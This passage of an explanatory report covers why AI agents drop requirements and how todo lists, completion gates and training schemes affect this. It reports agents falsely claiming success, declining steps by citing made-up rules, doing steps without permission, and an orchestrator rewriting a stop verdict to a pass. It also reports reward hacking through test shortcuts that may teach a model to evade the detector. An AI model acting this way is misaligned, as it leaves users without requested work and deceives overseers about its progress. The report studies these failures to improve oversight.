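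No published experiment appears to have compared how many requirements an agent drops with and without a todo tool. A useful experiment would give the same agent the same long requests with no list, with its own list, and with a list that a person had checked against the request. If only the checked list reduced the number of dropped requirements, the problem would lie in how the agent writes its list rather than in how it uses one.

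Existing results suggest that many dropped requirements never make it into the agent's plan. In the software projects that Zeng and colleagues studied, agents overlooked far more requirements while planning than they forgot later, so reminding them of their plans could have recovered very few of those they missed. Writing a list would have helped much more if it had made the agents read the requirements more carefully. However, in the DeCRIM experiments, even a human-verified list helped only slightly when the model still checked its own replies.

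A written list may help most when the agent's context is compacted, because anything the summary leaves out is otherwise lost. A separately stored list of constraints survived compaction well, but another model copied it directly from the user's messages, and the working agent did not maintain it.

### Todo tools in late 2026

By the end of August 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped giving their newest coding agents a todo tool by default. Anthropic turned its todo tools off by default that month for Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models, according to its release note *claude-code v2.1.233*, but left them on for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Developers can turn them back on, but Anthropic recommends this only for applications that log the agent's tasks or display its progress. Anthropic says it made the change because newer models keep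 track of multi-step work without a written list.

OpenAI enabled its planning tool by default in Codex in October 2025, in a change titled *Enable plan tool by default (#5384)*, and reversed the change on 31 August 2026. Vaughan's explanation differs from Anthropic's. Developers had connected Codex to outside task trackers such as Linear and Jira, and the model sometimes recorded a step in its own plan, sometimes in the tracker and sometimes in both. In automated runs, nobody was reading the plan. Turning the tool off also removes the planning instructions from Codex's built-in prompts, including those for subagents and compaction. Vaughan still recommends the tool for long interactive sessions without an outside tracker, because it helps the agent keep its place after compaction.

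OpenAI's change is therefore poor evidence that stronger models don't need lists. Anthropic's change is better evidence, because the company can observe many sessions and would have little reason to remove a tool that clearly helped. But Anthropic has published no figures, and a model can keep track of its steps while missing a requirement it never turned into a step. The agent that forgot the billing check was Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that no longer get the tools by default.

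OpenAI advises developers to remove any instruction for the model to announce a plan or give status updates during a run, because it can cause the model to stop before the work is done. This is probably because Codex ends a run when the model sends a message without a tool call, and a plan or status update may not include one. Recording the plan through a tool call avoids this, because the scaffold returns the result to the model and the run continues.

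A developer who turns the tool on can get more from it by reading the list before the agent starts work. Comparing the five items with the six requirements in the renaming request takes a few seconds, and the developer can then add the missing migration note before any reminder or compaction uses the list.

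## Checks that must pass before an agent may finish

Even if a developer adds the missing migration note to the agent's todo list, the agent may tick the item without writing the note, or stop while the item is still open. A completion gate is a check outside the agent's own judgement that must pass before the run may end. In the renaming example, it could work like this:

1. The agent writes "Done" without calling a tool, which would normally end the run.
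2. The scaffold runs a script that loads a configuration file with the old name, compares the function signatures and looks for the migration note.
3. The script finds no note, so the scaffold tells the agent what is missing and the run continues.
4. The agent writes the note and stops again. This time the script passes and the run ends.

The check can also be a test suite, or a second model that compares the result with the request. The scaffold needs to limit the number of attempts, because otherwise an agent that can't meet a requirement could never stop.

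### Who decides that the work is finished

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a survey of 17 widely used agent frameworks, found that several leave the decision to stop to the model, as Codex does. Developers can add a check themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code supports a "Stop hook", a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. If the script blocks the stop, the agent receives the script's reason and has to continue. Some coding tools also accept a goal condition in plain language, such as "all tests pass and the change log explains the migration", and a model judges whether the condition is met. If that model sees only the conversation, its judgment depends on what the agent has chosen to show.

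An agent's own final check is often too weak to decide whether it may finish. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to get the software behind research papers running. The agent stopped on its own in 102 of the 181 failed runs, and it reported success in 60 of those 102. Three of the five models had run a meaningful check in every failed run that they ended themselves, but the checks tested the wrong thing, were weaker than the benchmark's, or missed a requirement specific to the task.

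Some gates only remind the agent to check its work and leave it to judge the result. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes several that send one message when the agent first tries to stop, then accept its next attempt to stop. One message asks the agent to reread its changes for mistakes and missed requirements. Another tells it to run what it changed, look at the output, and write "unverified" if it can't. Some versions also send the message once 80% of the time limit has passed, because an agent that runs out of time before trying to stop would otherwise never receive it.

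*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter design. The agent submits a certificate of completion, and a program compares it with a task contract and with a log of evidence that the agent cannot alter. The result doesn't depend on the agent's account being accurate, but the program checks only the requirements in the contract, so a certificate can pass without the migration note if the contract leaves it out.

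LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reported a large gain from changing its coding agent's scaffold while keeping the same model. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. One of the changes was a check that intercepted the agent when it tried to finish and prompted it to verify its work against the task. LangChain made several other changes at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the 13.7-point gain came from this check.

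### Showing, advising and enforcing

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) tested enforcement separately from other changes. Its gate controls individual actions rather than the end of the run. It can block a wrong action but can't make the agent perform a missing one.

Each test simulates a procurement project. The agent receives a plan of 5 to 18 steps, such as requesting quotes and placing an order, some of which depend on others. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent must carry out each requested step once, unless the user has cancelled it or a step it depends on hasn't been done. It may repeat a step only when explicitly told to. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with the right code and order number. A program can check these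 lines exactly, but the test therefore measures bookkeeping rather than the ability to do the work.

Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions:

- **Raw transcript:** the agent sees only the plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** it also sees an accurate list of every step's status.
- **Advice:** each request comes with an instruction, for example that the step is already done and the agent should not repeat it.
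- **Enforcement:** the agent receives the same advice, and a program refuses to record a step that is finished, blocked or cancelled.

For the last two conditions, the agent's own model converts the plan into the record the gate uses, so the record can contain errors.

The table shows results for plans with ten steps. "Success" is the share of 128 conversations with no errors, so it is similar to an all-requirements rate. "Omissions" is the total number of steps across all 128 conversations that the agent should have carried out on request but didn't. Qwen3-235B is the larger model.

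| Condition | Qwen3-235B, success | Qwen3-235B, omissions | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, success | Qwen3.6-35B, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 38% | 35 | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 0 | 80% | 32% |
| Advice | 84% | 2 | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 0 | 95% | 98% |

Enforcement helped by preventing unwanted actions. It did little to reduce omissions because the checklist had already eliminated them. In related runs where Qwen3-235B had only the transcript, it repeated a finished step in 34–49% of the turns that invited this mistake, but omitted a requested step in only 1–4% of the turns that called for one.

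Omissions may have been rare because the user asked for each step when it was due. In the renaming request, nobody reminds the agent to write the migration note. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about forbidden and repeated actions than about dropped requirements.

Enforcement added 14 points over advice for Qwen3-235B and 30 for Qwen3.6-35B, which followed the advice less often. Qwen3-235B's gain was not statistically significant with reasoning, and part of its gain without reasoning came from the scoring. The main scoring counted a step as repeated when the agent declined to repeat it but cited its code and order number. More lenient scoring raised Qwen3-235B's success with advice from 84% to 90%, and the remaining gain from enforcement was no longer significant.

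The scoring also affects how the accurate checklist compares with lists that agents write themselves. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of conversations when it kept its own unverified list and 55% when it used the checklist. Under the lenient scoring, the figures were 81% and 79%. The agent also omitted four steps with its own list and none with the checklist, so its higher success rate with its own list is poor evidence that agents should keep their own lists to prevent omissions.

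When the agents called actual tools, enforcement added little. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 96% of conversations with advice and 98% with enforcement, and the gate never blocked an action. Qwen3.6-35B reached 88% with either. When the user asked for a step whose prerequisites were missing, it sometimes completed them without permission and then took the step. The gate allowed this because each action was valid by the time the agent took it.

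### Omissions caused by the gate

A gate can cause an agent to drop a requirement. In 1,280 conversations with the gate enforced, Qwen3-235B omitted 68 steps. In 35 of these cases, the gate's record wrongly showed the step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined a step it had been told to do, often citing a rule it had made up. In the other 16, the agent wrote a wrong code or order number. A simple program could have caught the faulty records by looking for contradictions, such as a step that still depended on a cancelled one.

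The gate also has to identify which step the user means. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the gate still identified the right step about 98% of the time. But the success rate fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with advice, while it did not fall with the raw transcript. When the gate confused two steps, it could report an unfinished step as done, and the agent then left that step out.

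In another test, the researchers deliberately corrupted the gate's record. In 12 conversations, the only corruption was a step falsely marked as done, and all 12 failed. A completion gate that relies on the ticks in an agent's todo list would have the same weakness.

Refusing an action can also lead to a false report. In 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, the user saw a reply that read as though the work was done, because the agent learned of the refusal only on the next turn. When the gate returned the refusal to the agent immediately, none of the replies after 89 refusals had this problem. For the same reason, a completion gate should run before the user sees the agent's closing message.

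Enforcement worked best where clear rules determined whether an action was allowed. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, it raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54%. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise that a deferred task is due, Qwen3-235B scored 77% with the record on display and 70–72% with the gates. One gate refused about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run, 17 of which were correct, and lowered the model's score from 63% to 55%. A gate for a requirement such as "explain the change clearly to users" would also depend on a judgement that may be wrong.

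### A graph of requirements for phone tasks

For a longer request, the scaffold needs a record of what remains to be done. *From Interaction to Capability* (Chen, Li and Qin, October 2026) describes such a record for agents that operate phone applications by tapping and typing. At the start, a language model turns the request into a graph. Each node is a requirement, either information to find or a result to achieve, and each link shows that one requirement needs the result of another.

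Suppose the user asks the agent to look up an event and notify a contact. The graph contains the event's details, the contact's address and the notification, which depends on the other two. Each requirement has a rule about what evidence shows it is complete. For example, a result counts as saved only when a suitable confirmation appears on the screen. Text typed into a form is only a draft, and pressing "Save" is only an attempt. After each step, the system updates the graph and shows the agent which requirements are open and which of those it has the information to start.

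This record raised the success rate of an agent running Qwen3-VL-32B from 12.0% to 28.2% on 117 phone tasks. The full system, which also stores screenshots and reuses operations learned from earlier tasks, reached 34.2%. The record both tracks requirements and carries facts from one application to the next, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of tracking alone.

The graph guides the agent but does not stop it from finishing early. The benchmark also ended each run as soon as it detected success, so a successful agent did not have to recognise that it had completed the task.

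By default, the system aims for a graph of at most 12 requirements, but it can exceed 12 because it also keeps any requirements that the retained ones depend on. This rule doesn't protect a requirement that nothing else depends on, such as the migration note, which itself depends on the finished rename. In a request with 20 parts, the graph could leave out several such requirements.

The agent would still have the original request and might complete requirements missing from the graph, but a completion gate that relied on the graph would let it finish without them. The phone tasks involve at most three applications, so they probably rarely reach this limit. A developer using such a graph as a gate should raise the target for long requests and compare the graph with the request before the run starts.

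### A gated workflow with half its tasks unfinished

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the records of a workflow they had designed for Claude Code. The agent writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user must approve each one before the next stage. A reviewer subagent checks each document for a fixed list of defects. An orchestrator then sends the tasks, one at a time by default, to subagents that may change only the listed files.

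The audit, published in November 2026, covers nine pieces of work in seven projects, including software, books and the paper itself. Five of the nine pieces were complete. The agents had checked off 288 of the 581 tasks on the lists, or about 50%. Of the 293 unfinished tasks, 291 belonged to two large book revisions that were interrupted or still in progress, so the 50% figure is not a rate of dropped requirements.

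The other two unfinished tasks were in projects that had completed 28 of 29 tasks and 49 of 50, and whose logs marked them as interrupted and in progress. An agent reporting from memory could easily have called either project done. The open checkboxes also let later sessions resume the work. But a visible record doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In one book, a subagent noted on four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The orchestrator copied each note into the log, but nobody fixed the problem until the authors read the chapter.

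The reviewer reported eight cases in which a specification did not cover something in the decision record, and three in which a plan had no step for a criterion in the specification. Abdo and Brom did not verify these findings or count the defects that the reviewer missed.

During execution, the orchestrator checked after each block of tasks for changes to files that no task had listed. It reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks and was supposed to stop work each time, but did so only four times. In one case, it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original verdict remained, but the orchestrator continued to the next block.

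The orchestrator could do this because it ran the checks and recorded the results itself. Abdo and Brom suggest moving the checks and stops into the software around the model, but they have not tested this. They also had no comparison without the workflow, so the audit cannot show how many omissions or unwanted changes the workflow prevented.

### Training models to finish the whole request

Developers can also apply an all-or-nothing check during training. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a method that rewards a response only if it meets every criterion in its grading rubric. A response that meets nine of ten requirements earns nothing, instead of the 90% it would earn with partial credit, so the model has more reason to meet the last one.

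The drawback is that a model may earn no reward on long requests, because it rarely meets every requirement. The reward also can't teach the model to meet a requirement that the rubric omits.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, used developers' reactions in place of a rubric. The team collected about 125,000 conversations between the company's engineers and a coding assistant, and a judge model labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, neutral or negative. Training then made behaviour that drew a positive reaction more likely and behaviour that drew a negative one less likely.

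The team scored omission as one of six problems after training, but the reward had no separate term for it. On tasks that the models solved, the trained model did 0.5–6.8% better than an ordinarily trained one in every category. On unsolved tasks, the largest gains were in efficiency and communication. The method may therefore reduce omissions somewhat, but it does not target them, and the model can learn only from omissions that a developer notices and reacts to.

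### Passing the check without doing the work

A model trained to pass a check may learn to pass it without doing the work. The Qwen team trained a model to fix bugs, using test results as the reward. Averaged across three benchmarks, 28.6% of its attempts passed the tests using a detected shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. When the team penalised such shortcuts during training, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the monitor that detected the shortcuts also supplied the penalties, so the model may partly have learned to avoid detection.

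Although a completion gate used only at run time doesn't retrain the model, it lets the agent keep working until the check passes. The runs in *Building to the Test* showed that hiding the test code is not enough to prevent this. A better gate for those runs would also have checked that the demonstration application used the requested library.

A second model can look for such problems, but it may be too lenient. *The Verification Horizon* describes an evaluator that turns a specification into a checklist and inspects the finished project. It sometimes read the code without running it, excused failed tests, or repaired the code before grading it. Better instructions raised its accuracy at choosing the best of up to four versions of a project from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a more detailed set then lowered it to 59.6%. An evaluator this unreliable should not be the only check.

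The time and compute a check needs depend mostly on the kind of check. In the procurement tests, the gates used no more tokens than the raw transcript, because the agent's replies were shorter. A large test suite or a second agent takes much more time and compute, and every failed check adds another round of work. It makes sense to run fast scripts first and use a second model only for requirements that scripts can't judge.

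For the renaming request, scripts can test the alias and compare the public signatures, while a second model reads the documentation and the migration note. The developer should write the gate's list of requirements from the original message, not from the agent's plan. If the agent runs out of attempts, the scaffold should end the run with a list of the requirements still open, so the developer doesn't think the task is finished.
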